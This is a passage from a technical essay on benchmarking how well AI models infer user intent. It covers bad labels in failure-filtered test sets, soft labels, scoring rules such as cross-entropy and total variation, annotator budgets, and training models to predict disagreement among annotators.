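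However, most of the labels on the surviving items can probably be recovered from the descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87%, so the real continuation can be recognized. When a much weaker model was given Gemini's written reasoning, with references to the answer options masked, its score rose from 6% to 60%. Some of that gain may come from hints that survived the masking, because the reasoning still described how Gemini had eliminated the other options.

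The retrospective items look safer, but three lay participants who answered 900 of them without seeing the intended answers were right between 24% and 32% of the time, about what guessing would give. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to lapses in attention and the effort of following specialised conversations, which could well explain most of the result. But the verifiers had been checking proposed answers, and it is easier to agree that an answer is acceptable than to arrive at it unaided, so high agreement among verifiers is weaker evidence for a label than high agreement among people who produce the answer themselves.

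The remaining items, however good, cannot test what a model does when a message supports more than one reading. Two coding assistants may both handle clear requests well but respond differently to a message like the login one. The first repairs the code without comment, while the second says that the tests may be out of date and asks whether to change the code or the tests. A benchmark that has dropped every such item will give both assistants the same score, even though most users would notice the difference within a day.

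Filtering also raises the average score. If a model is right on 95% of clear items and 60% of contested ones, and 54% of the original items are clear, it scores 79% on everything and 95% after filtering. A reader who sees only the 95% would expect far fewer misunderstandings than users will meet, because real requests include contested ones. At a minimum, a paper should report how many items it removed and how models do on them. It could also release the contested items as a separate set, without gold labels if necessary.

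### Keeping only the items models fail

Builders also filter in the opposite direction, to make a benchmark harder. For the Gem Set of *IntentGrasp*, Yin and colleagues took the questions that all eleven open models had got wrong on their first attempt, and sampled them to balance the subject areas. On the resulting 470 items, 17 of 20 models scored below the guess rate of 15.2%, including the eleven whose errors had been used to select the items. Of the other nine, six scored below the guess rate and three above it, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest at 24.7%.

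The order of the options explains little of this. When Yin and colleagues shuffled the options and reran the eleven open models, the models' average rose from under 2% to about 5%, still far below chance. So the models fail these items consistently, either because the items are hard or because the labels are bad.

A filter that keeps only the items all models fail can raise the share of bad labels. Suppose 10% of the labels in the full test are bad, meaning that the gold answer is wrong or another option fits just as well. Suppose also that all eleven models fail 85% of the items with bad labels and 15% of those with good ones. Out of 1,000 items, the filter keeps 85 of the 100 with bad labels and 135 of the 900 with good ones, so bad labels make up 85 of the 220 remaining items, or 39%.

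Nobody has relabelled the Gem Set, so the 39% is inferred from assumed rates, not measured. It changes a good deal with those assumptions. If 5% of the original labels were bad, the share would be 23%, and if 20% were, it would be 59%. The share also depends on how many times more often a bad item survives the filter than a good one. If the models failed 60% of bad items and 25% of good ones, it would be 21%.

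Measurements on other benchmarks suggest that the assumed rates aren't extreme. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied filters of this kind to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 test images people have since relabelled. According to the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 of the main image classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a classifier could name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which are the items a hard benchmark is meant to contain. Guo's figures imply that mislabelled images survived the filter about 12 times as often as correctly labelled ones, compared with fewer than 6 times in the assumed example.

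Guo also examined a benchmark of questions about pictures in which ten people answer each question, and called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them had given it. Questions with disputed answers are a closer parallel to contested items, though interpreting photographs is very different from interpreting user intent. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions in the sample, a median of 44% of the questions each model failed, and 66% of the questions all six models failed.

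Coding benchmarks show something similar. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions, and it reported this when explaining why it had stopped using the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was invalid. OpenAI's faulty tasks alone would make up 16% of the set, so the two figures can't come from the same standard. Even so, different standards probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

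Failure-based filters don't always produce an excess of wrong or disputed labels. Guo found no excess of wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a published benchmark built from classifiers' mistakes. A set of adversarial questions about pictures had fewer disputed answers than the ordinary set, 10.5% against 19.2%. In both cases, people had reviewed what the filter let through and removed unclear images or invalid questions. Yin and colleagues instead followed their filter with sampling to balance the subjects, which doesn't screen out bad labels.

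### Evidence that the Gem Set's labels mean something

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 262,759 examples from the same source datasets as the Gem Set. One model's score on the Gem Set rose from 3.6% to 32.5% and the other's from 5.3% to 30.0%, both higher than any model in the study that was not fine-tuned. The labels must follow some pattern that carries over from the training examples to the test, because fine-tuning would not have helped if they were random noise.

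That pattern could reflect an understanding of what people want, or just the labelling habits of particular datasets. To help separate these explanations, Yin and colleagues trained the models on every subject area except the one used for testing. Scores still improved, which they present as evidence of strong generalisation. On the Gem Set, though, the two models averaged only about 12% and 11% across the twelve areas, below the guess rate. Most of the improvement disappeared when the models hadn't seen labels from the test area.

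The items on empathetic replies show this most clearly. The smaller model scored 0.5% on them before training, 46% after training on all the areas, and 3% when training left that area out. One expert labelled these items using a specialised scheme for classifying what a sympathetic reply is meant to do. Thousands of examples can teach a model how that expert separates the categories, but without them it may understand the conversation well and still pick a neighbouring category.

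The fine-tuning result is good evidence that the labels are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are right, since it is also compatible with a large share of them being wrong. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, a model could still score 61% by getting all the correctly labeled items right, and the fine-tuned models reached only about half of that.

A better argument for the labels is that stronger models do better on them. Among the nine models that played no part in the selection, the three that scored highest on the full test also scored highest on the Gem Set, and the two rankings are close overall (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings). If the labels were mostly wrong, stronger models should have little or no advantage. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual items. It estimates each model's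 ability from the whole benchmark and flags items whose pattern of right and wrong answers suggests a bad label.

Bad labels alone couldn't explain the low scores either. Even if 39% of the items were bad and GPT-5.4 got all of them wrong, its 11.7% overall would mean it got only 19% of the good ones right. The Gem Set probably contains both a substantial number of bad or debatable labels and many items that were hard for the models of early 2026, but the scores can't show how many there are of each.

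The published human figures don't show how well people do on the Gem Set. Yin and colleagues estimate human performance at 83.3% on the Gem Set and 81.1% on the full test, which would mean that people find the hard subset slightly easier than the whole. This happened because they gave every item the human score of its source dataset, however difficult the item was, so choosing harder items from a dataset couldn't lower the estimate. Only 20 of the 49 source datasets had a score to use. Some of these scores are raw agreement, some are kappa or alpha, and one is a model's accuracy. Three datasets count as 100% because experts had labelled them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is an imperfect substitute for testing people, and it is a very poor one for this subset.

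The direct remedy is to relabel the set. With five new annotators per item, the Gem Set would need 2,350 judgements, which is few compared with the quarter of a million training examples. The resulting benchmark might well be smaller but still difficult. Guo took 5,735 images that most classifiers had got wrong and kept only the 444 that both sets of new labels confirmed as clear. Other models' accuracy rose from 22% to only 44%.

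Builders can also create hard items without looking at which items models get wrong. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, acknowledges that its main hard subset is biased because it consists of items those models got wrong. It therefore added 139 items made harder by putting a small flaw in the better answer and adding true statements to the worse one. An intent benchmark could do the same with requests whose writers have already said what they wanted. For example, if a developer has confirmed that the tests are out of date, a builder could move the remark about the redesigned page to earlier in the conversation or surround it with other details. This would make the item harder, and the gold label would still come from the user.

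## Soft labels and how to score a model against them

A builder can keep all ten votes, including the four against A, as a soft label, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers. The probabilities are usually the vote shares, which are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the login item. The evaluator then gets a distribution from the model and measures how far it is from the soft label.

### Building the label

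Vote shares are coarse when there are few annotators. In *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers judged whether each of 436 Yorùbá texts was sarcastic, so the share of sarcastic votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All three agreed on 363 texts. The soft labels for those texts imply that no reader would disagree, but three votes are too few to establish that.

One way to soften such labels is to add imaginary votes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) adds one vote to each side of a yes-or-no question, so k yes votes out of N become (k + 1) / (N + 2). Three yes votes out of three then give 0.8 instead of 1. Adding one vote for each option on the login item would change its soft label to (0.54, 0.31, 0.15).

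An annotator who can't choose between A and B could also give half a vote to each. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases on a four-level scale, lets raters place a case on the boundary between two levels and counts this as half a vote for each.

### Measuring the gap

In the formulas below, p(k) is the soft label's value for answer k, q(k) is the model's, and ln is the natural logarithm.

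Cross-entropy is the most common measure:

CE = − Σ p(k) × ln q(k)

The lowest value cross-entropy can take is the entropy of the soft label itself, which is 0.90 nats for the login item (the 1.30 bits given earlier). Subtracting this entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction matches the soft label exactly. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes, the two measures differ only by this entropy, so they rank models identically on the same items.

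The Brier score adds up squared errors. It originally compared a forecast with a single correct answer, but *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses a version for soft labels:

Brier = Σ (q(k) − p(k))²

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute errors:

TV = ½ × Σ |q(k) − p(k)|

Total variation distance is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match the distribution of annotators' labels. At a value of 0.2, 20% would have to move.

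Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m:

JSD = ½ × Σ p(k) × ln(p(k) / m(k)) + ½ × Σ q(k) × ln(q(k) / m(k))

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69) and stays finite even if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some annotators chose. Published values aren't always comparable, because some papers report the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, under the same abbreviation, and some leave out the ½ in total variation, which doubles the value.

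None of these measures takes account of any order among the answers. Suppose the question about the login message were how much of the project the user is willing to have changed: a little, a fair amount or anything necessary. If annotators split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) has moved 0.2 from "a little" to the next level, while one that predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has moved it to the far end. Total variation is 0.2 for both. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moved:

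W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Here P(k) and Q(k) are running totals up to level k. The distance is 0.2 for the first prediction and 0.4 for the second. The distance doesn't suit the original login question, because A, B and C have no natural order.

### Two models that swap places

Take two models that answer the login item differently. The confident model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the hesitant model predicts (0.45, 0.50, 0.05).

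| Score | Confident model | Hesitant model | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote accuracy (higher is better) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0 |

The confident model scores higher on majority-vote accuracy because its top answer is A, the majority's choice. The hesitant model ranks B above A, but it has the lower (better) score on every other measure in the table.

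Accuracy depends only on whether the model's top answer is the most popular reading, while cross-entropy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the other readings annotators chose. The confident model's cross-entropy is 1.26, and 0.90 of that comes from giving B a probability of 5% when 30% of annotators chose it. Whether that deserves a heavy penalty depends on how the model will be used. If an assistant has to act without asking, its top answer matters most, but if it can ask the user, it has to treat B as a serious possibility.

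Accuracy and distance measures can also rank models differently in real data. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compares three models trained on an expert's full profile of likely scripts with one trained on single labels. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but all three full-profile models were significantly closer to the expert by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The paper notes that this comparison isn't neutral, because those models were trained to minimise something very similar. Any model tuned to predict vote shares will probably have the same advantage, so it is sensible to report accuracy alongside a distance, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does.

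A model can match how much annotators disagree and still be wrong about which answers they prefer. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) includes a measure that subtracts the entropy of the human votes from the entropy of the model's prediction. On the login item, a prediction of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) would get a perfect score of zero, even though it gives the highest probability to the answer that only one annotator chose.

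### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is proper because it equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the prediction matches that distribution. The Brier score is also proper. When a prediction is scored against single votes, its average Brier score is the soft-label Brier score plus Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k)), which doesn't depend on the prediction.

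Total variation fails this test when there is only one vote per item. Its expected value against a single vote is 1 − Σ p(k) × q(k), and lower is better. If annotators split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 across many votes, a model that reports those numbers scores 0.54, while one that puts all its probability on A scores 0.40. Jensen-Shannon divergence has a milder form of the same problem. On a yes-or-no question where 60% of people would say yes, a model scored on single votes does best by predicting about 66%. The problem fades as panels grow and the vote shares get closer to their true values.

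Cross-entropy has a different weakness: it has no upper limit. A prediction of (0.65, 0.35, 0) has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the login item's soft label, which is closer than either model's prediction. But its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives zero probability to C, which one annotator chose, possibly by a misclick. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition in predicting disagreement, cites counterintuitive properties of cross-entropy and replaces it with the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and the Manhattan distance (twice the total variation) for the rest.

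For small panels, the drawbacks of that choice outweigh its benefits. Cross-entropy with a minimum on each predicted probability, say 1%, is better because the minimum prevents one stray vote from deciding the result. Total variation is easier to interpret and could be reported alongside cross-entropy when panels are large.

### Scoring a single answer

Many assistants give only a single answer. To score one against a soft label, an evaluator can use an expected confusion matrix. An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a model gave each answer when each answer was correct. The expected version divides each item among the possible correct answers according to its soft label. If a model answers A on the login item, the evaluator adds 0.6 to the cell for "A correct, A given", 0.3 to "B correct, A given" and 0.1 to "C correct, A given". After adding all the items, the evaluator computes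 precision, recall and F1 as usual.

Under this scoring, answering A earns 0.6 and answering B earns 0.3. The confident model still scores higher than the hesitant one, but by 0.3 instead of 1. Contested items therefore affect the total score less than clear ones, and a model still scores best by giving the most popular answer.

Hakimi and colleagues used this method to check a comparison of classifiers that detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 had outperformed those trained on 3,800 human labels for three of the four base models tested, and scoring against soft labels gave the same result for all four.

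The scores depended heavily on how the team built the soft labels. One base model had ordinary F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.73. Its scores fell to 0.63 and 0.60 against smoothed vote shares, but were 0.77 and 0.71 against probabilities from the Dawid-Skene algorithm. Much of the drop with vote shares probably comes from the smoothing. Most items had three votes, so even a correct answer on a unanimous item scored only 0.8.

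If annotators grade an assistant's work instead of choosing an interpretation, the evaluator can give partial credit in a similar way. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses a model like Dawid-Skene to estimate the probability that a response is wrong, partly right or right. The response's score is the average of 0, 0.5 and 1, weighted by those probabilities, so a response with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would earn 0.65. The paper argues that majority votes make rankings unstable, because removing one annotator can flip any item decided by a single vote. However, such a flip changes the ranking only when systems' scores are close. The paper's guarantee of stability also assumes that the statistical model is right, which it won't be if annotators share a misreading.

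### Getting a distribution from a model

Evaluators can obtain a model's distribution in three ways, and the choice can change which model wins.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, so the evaluator can ask for a letter, read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C", and rescale them to add up to 1. Some companies don't release these probabilities. The probabilities are also less informative for a model that reasons at length first, because it has usually settled on a letter by the time it answers.

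Repeated sampling works with any model. The evaluator asks the same question many times and counts the answers, as *AcuityBench* does. But rare answers may not appear. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time. If the confident model gave A nine times and B once, its distribution would be (0.9, 0.1, 0) and its cross-entropy would be infinite. Adding one imaginary answer per option to the counts would lower the cross-entropy to 0.98, slightly better than the hesitant model's 0.99 and much better than the 1.26 from the confident model's token probabilities.

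Both methods depend on temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less varied. At temperature T, the model's probabilities become proportional to q(k)^(1/T), so a value above 1 makes them more even. At T = 2, the confident model's prediction becomes (0.68, 0.16, 0.16) and the hesitant model's becomes (0.42, 0.44, 0.14). Both now have a cross-entropy of 0.96, so the hesitant model has lost its advantage even though neither model's ranking has changed.

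The evaluator can also ask the model to state percentages. The wording matters because "How likely is it that the user wants A?" and "What share of people would choose A?" can have different answers. Stated percentages also vary from one run to the next. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) measures this variation as the average distance between the soft labels a model predicts for the same problem on repeated attempts. An evaluator who uses stated percentages should report a measure of this variation and the exact question asked.

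Comparisons between models are fair only if every model's distribution comes from the same method and settings. Tuning each model's temperature on separate items first is also reasonable, since a poor score may otherwise reflect only a badly chosen temperature.

### Sampling error

Ten annotators are a sample of the people who might have labelled the item. If the true share for A is p and n people vote, the standard error of the vote share is

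√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If the true share is 0.6, the standard error of a soft label is about 0.15 with 10 annotators and 0.05 with 100. A soft label of 0.6 from ten people is therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

Because of this error, even a model that predicts the true shares exactly would have an average distance above zero. On the login item, its total variation from soft labels based on three random annotators would average 0.29, about the same as the confident model's distance from the true shares. The average would be 0.15 with ten annotators and 0.05 with 100.

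One way to estimate the floor is to compare human annotators with each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.49 between a group of models and human annotators on its detailed labels. This is close to the 0.45 between one part of the human panel and another, and well below the 0.75 for randomised labels. The human figure is probably a little too high as a target, since splitting a panel leaves fewer votes on each side.

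Sampling error can also reverse the ranking on a single item. The confident model has the lower cross-entropy whenever A gets more than 3.3 times as many votes as B. With true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that would happen 34% of the time with three annotators, 31% with ten and about 2% with 100. Since ten annotators are hardly better than three here, a benchmark relies on averaging over many items, and its builder has to decide how to divide a budget between items and annotators.

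### More items or more annotators per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off by simulation. They fitted vote distributions to five sets of real labels, on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety, and generated answers from two artificial models. One model drew its answers from the same distribution as the human votes, and the other was noisier. They varied the number of items and the number of responses per item, and tested whether each combination was enough to detect the better model.

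The best number of labels per item depended on the score. For majority-vote accuracy, one or two usually worked best, while for total variation the best designs had between 40 and 240. In every dataset, the difference could be detected with at least one score using 1,000 labels or fewer in total. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten.

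Those designs are less practical for real models because they cover so few items. On the toxicity data, the best result for total variation used 1,000 labels at 120 per item, which covers only about eight comments. On one set of job-related tweets, it used 250 labels at 240 per item, which covers a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation where one model is noisier everywhere, but real models differ from one kind of request to another, so eight messages can't show whether an assistant understands its users.

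The simulation also gave each artificial model as many responses per item as there were human votes. Raising that number therefore improved the estimate of the models' distributions as well as the people's. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't cover models that output soft labels directly. This matters for cross-entropy and KL divergence. If the models' probabilities are known, the difference between two models' scores on an item is just an average over votes. With a budget of B labels and K annotators per item, the variance of the difference over the whole benchmark is

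(K × variance between items + variance between votes on an item) / B

This is smallest when K is 1, so someone who only wants to know which of two models has the lower cross-entropy should buy more items.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. Studies that collected one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies that collected two ratings per document for half as many documents. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) instead studied how annotators confuse one label with another, and found that a few items with many votes worked reasonably well, while many items with few votes did not. The two results are compatible because ranking systems and describing disagreement are different tasks.

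The number of different people matters too. An engineer who always blames the tests will affect every item they label, so their votes aren't independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the analysis while keeping track of who gave which label. On toxicity data that people had labelled in batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. If the same ten people label every item in a benchmark, it provides less evidence about how people in general read messages than the number of votes suggests.

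An intent benchmark could reasonably use both designs, with a few annotators per request on a wide range of requests to compare models, and 50 or more per request on a random subset to study disagreement. The subset should be random because choosing only requests that already look contested would miss those on which a few annotators happened to agree.

### Vote shares and the probability that the user meant A

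Even with unlimited annotators, a soft label of 0.6 doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the user wanted the code repaired, because votes don't record how unsure each annotator was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, point out that if every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another, they will all choose the first. On the login item, annotators who each thought A only 55% likely would all vote for it, and the soft label would be (1, 0, 0).

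Vote shares can also understate the probability that the leading answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that if two answers are equally likely beforehand and each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, an answer that leads 8 votes to 6 is 84.5% likely to be right, though its vote share is only 57%.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested vote shares as probabilities on 39 datasets with reference labels. It grouped items by the leading answer's share and checked how often that answer was correct. Vote shares were usually too low, with an average error of 12 percentage points. Dawid-Skene tended to give probabilities that were too high.

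This might suggest that the true probability of A on the login item is above 0.6. But the reference labels in those datasets are not users' accounts of what they meant, and annotators who share a misreading can make vote shares too high. In the sarcasm study by Oprea and Magdy, the tweets that outsiders labelled sarcastic all had vote shares of at least 67%, but only 55% of them were meant that way. (Sincere tweets far outnumbered sarcastic ones in that test set, which makes false alarms more common.)

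This matters a great deal if the benchmark aims to find out what the user wanted, but not if it aims to predict how observers read a message, because the vote share is then exactly the quantity to estimate. The hesitant model beats the confident one on cross-entropy only if A is less than 3.3 times as likely as B. In the vote shares, that ratio is 2. If the vote shares are too low for the leading answer and the true probabilities are closer to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), the ratio is about 4 and the confident model wins, with a cross-entropy of 0.73 against 0.83.

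### Asking annotators for probabilities

Votes don't record how unsure each annotator was, so Collins and colleagues asked annotators directly. They showed 248 people small, blurry photographs and asked for the most likely label and its probability as a percentage, an optional second label with its own percentage, and any labels that were definitely wrong. For each annotator, they spread the leftover probability over the labels that person hadn't ruled out, then averaged across annotators.

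With about six annotators per image, the soft labels resembled an existing set built from about 51 votes per image, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets' entropies. Image classifiers trained on either set performed about equally well. Each answer took much longer, so the cost fell by a smaller proportion than the number of annotators.

This method could change the leading answer on the login item. Suppose the six people who chose A assign 55% to A, 40% to B and 5% to C. The three who chose B assign 30%, 65% and 5%, and the one who chose C assigns 20%, 20% and 60%. The averages are 44% for A, 45.5% for B and 10.5% for C. B is slightly ahead because the people who chose A were less sure of their answer than those who chose B.

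The question put to annotators has to be about what the user meant. Collins and colleagues also told their annotators to consider how 100 other workers might respond, which suits an effort to reproduce vote shares but mixes an annotator's own doubt with a forecast of other people's answers. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset about reactions to rumours, has the same problem at the midpoint of its five-point confidence scale, which means that the annotator is fairly sure but expects others may well disagree. For an intent benchmark, "How likely is it that this user wants the tests changed?" is clearer. This also differs from asking which answers are reasonable, because an annotator can find an answer reasonable but unlikely.

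People also use such scales differently, so one person's 90% may be another's 70%. *SCRum-9* corrects for this by adjusting each annotator's confidence based on how often they agree with the others. That helps with overconfident people, but it also discounts an engineer who is rightly confident in an unpopular reading. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from a few annotators' confidence and second choices, but tests them on items where people largely agree, so its results are weak evidence about contested items.

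### Checking vote shares against users

Stated probabilities can still be wrong if all the annotators lack the same fact. The only direct check is to compare soft labels with first-party labels. A builder could take 100 requests on which the leading answer got about 60% of the votes and ask the users what they wanted. If 45 users confirm the leading answer, then a leading answer with 60% of the votes on that kind of request has about a 45% chance of being correct, give or take 10 percentage points.

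The builder can then correct the soft labels for the remaining items. Singer and colleagues do this with the temperature formula, choosing the value of T that best fits items with known answers. A temperature of 0.5, for example, would turn (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into the (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) used above. On their 39 datasets, this correction reduced the average error only from 12.0 to 10.6 percentage points. The error fell to 8.5 points when they averaged the vote shares with the Dawid-Skene probabilities before applying the formula.

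Changing the temperature can make a soft label more or less certain, but it can't change the order of the answers. If annotators tend to think the code should be fixed (A) in messages whose writers mostly wanted the tests changed (B), A will rank above B at any temperature. To correct that, the builder needs enough first-party labels to estimate, for each kind of request, how often users wanted B when most annotators chose A.

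## Training and testing models to predict disagreement

A deployed assistant receives messages that nobody has voted on. If it could predict how people would divide over a new message, it would have some idea of when its own first reading is risky. Researchers train models to predict this division using past items that each have several votes. Their methods differ in how they present the votes to the model and whether they track who cast them.

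### What a model learns from the login item

Suppose the training data includes the login message and its ten votes. Ordinary training on majority labels uses (1, 0, 0) as the target, which trains the model to predict that nobody would choose B.

Soft-label training uses the vote shares as the target. Training adjusts the model's prediction q to reduce the cross-entropy:

loss = −(0.6 × ln q(A) + 0.3 × ln q(B) + 0.1 × ln q(C))

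This loss is smallest when q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three numbers to defend the loss, which is smallest at the same point as the KL divergence from the votes to the prediction. The paper mistakenly says that the divergence in the opposite direction would be smallest at (1, 0, 0). That divergence is 0.51 at (1, 0, 0) and zero at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The direction only matters when a model can't match the votes exactly.

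Another method is to train the model on every individual label. The login message appears in the training data ten times, labeled A six times, B three times and C once. The average loss over those ten copies equals the formula above, so the model should end up with the same prediction.

A perspectivist model also receives the identity of each annotator. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) compares two common designs. The first processes the text the same way for every annotator but has a separate output layer for each. The second learns a list of numbers for each annotator, called an embedding, and combines it with the model's representation of the text before a shared output layer.

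| Training method | What the model sees | Output after perfect learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | one copy, labelled A | (1, 0, 0) |
| Soft label | one copy with the vote shares | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Individual labels | ten copies, one per vote | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Perspectivist | ten copies, each with an annotator's identity | a separate answer for each annotator: six A, three B, one C |

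Counting the perspectivist model's ten answers gives the soft label again, but the model also predicts who would give each answer, for example that the engineer who distrusts tests would choose B.

### What soft labels add

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on natural language inference, politeness ratings and hard-to-classify photographs. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the votes on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper reports an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but its results show a fall that large only for the photographs. The falls on the two text datasets were 13% and 16%, so the average is 20%.

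A model can also get closer to the votes simply by being less confident about everything. Entropy correlation is a way to check for this. It is the correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the votes, so it is high only if the model is more uncertain about the items people disagree on.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used this measure to test soft labels against label smoothing, a substitute that needs only each item's majority label. Smoothing starts from the majority label and spreads a fixed share of the probability evenly over all the answers. With a share of 30%, the target for the login item is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the same as for an item on which all ten annotators chose A.

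Kohli trained a small language model on inference items with 100 votes each. Soft labels gave an entropy correlation of 0.643. Label smoothing at five strengths gave correlations between 0.446 and 0.489, no real improvement on the 0.487 from majority labels. Smoothing reduced the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while soft labels reduced it to 0.136. The heaviest smoothing beat soft labels on the third of items with the most disagreement, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large. An assistant trained that way would hedge even on clear requests.

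The underlying model matters at least as much as the labels. On the same collection of inference items, Singh and colleagues' soft-label classifier reached an entropy correlation of only 0.284, well below that of Kohli's model, which was trained on majority labels. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model, while Kohli fine-tuned an entire model that had already learned the task.

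Kohli also repeated the training with soft labels built from fewer votes. The table shows how much of the improvement from replacing majority labels with 100-vote soft labels remained.

| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the leading answer, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Entropy depends more on the small shares, such as the one vote for C. So ten votes per item may be enough for a model that has to match vote shares, while one that has to recognise contested messages needs 20 to 50. These numbers are probably a little too low, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. Kohli also kept the number of training items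 fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money for extra votes would be better spent on more items.

Part of the benefit of collecting more votes comes from correcting bad labels rather than from capturing disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects on image data. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, replacing the original label with the new majority label raised accuracy by 9.0 to 14.8 percentage points on images without disagreement. Using the full vote shares (soft labels) added another 4.0 to 7.1 points. If a study compared soft labels only with the original labels, both gains would appear to come from soft labels.

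Soft labels and individual labels have the same target, but they don't always work equally well. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on soft labels and on single votes that changed from one pass through the data to the next. For the login item, the single-vote method could show the model A in six passes out of ten, B in three and C in one. With about 50 votes per image, the two methods were indistinguishable (cross-entropy of 0.51 for both, against 0.73 for majority labels). With only five votes per image, single votes did better, at 0.56 against 0.59 for soft labels.

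Training on single votes worked better than training on soft labels in all twelve comparisons with reduced numbers of votes, but each comparison used only five training runs, too few for any one to be conclusive after correction for multiple tests. This is plausibly because a soft label from five votes is often wrong, and a model trained on the same wrong target 200 times learns it more firmly than one whose target keeps changing. A builder with three to five votes per message could reasonably train on individual votes.

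More elaborate training methods don't seem to be worth the extra effort. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 methods on six datasets in 2025, and according to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), soft labels and individual labels beat the more complex methods.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The broadest public test of these methods is a competition called Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to its third edition, which the organisers describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. It used four datasets:

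- about 7,000 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, from Jang and Frassinelli's study
- about 18,800 replies on Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, marked as ironic or not
- 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 for how far one paraphrases the other
- the 500 inference items that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used to study annotation errors

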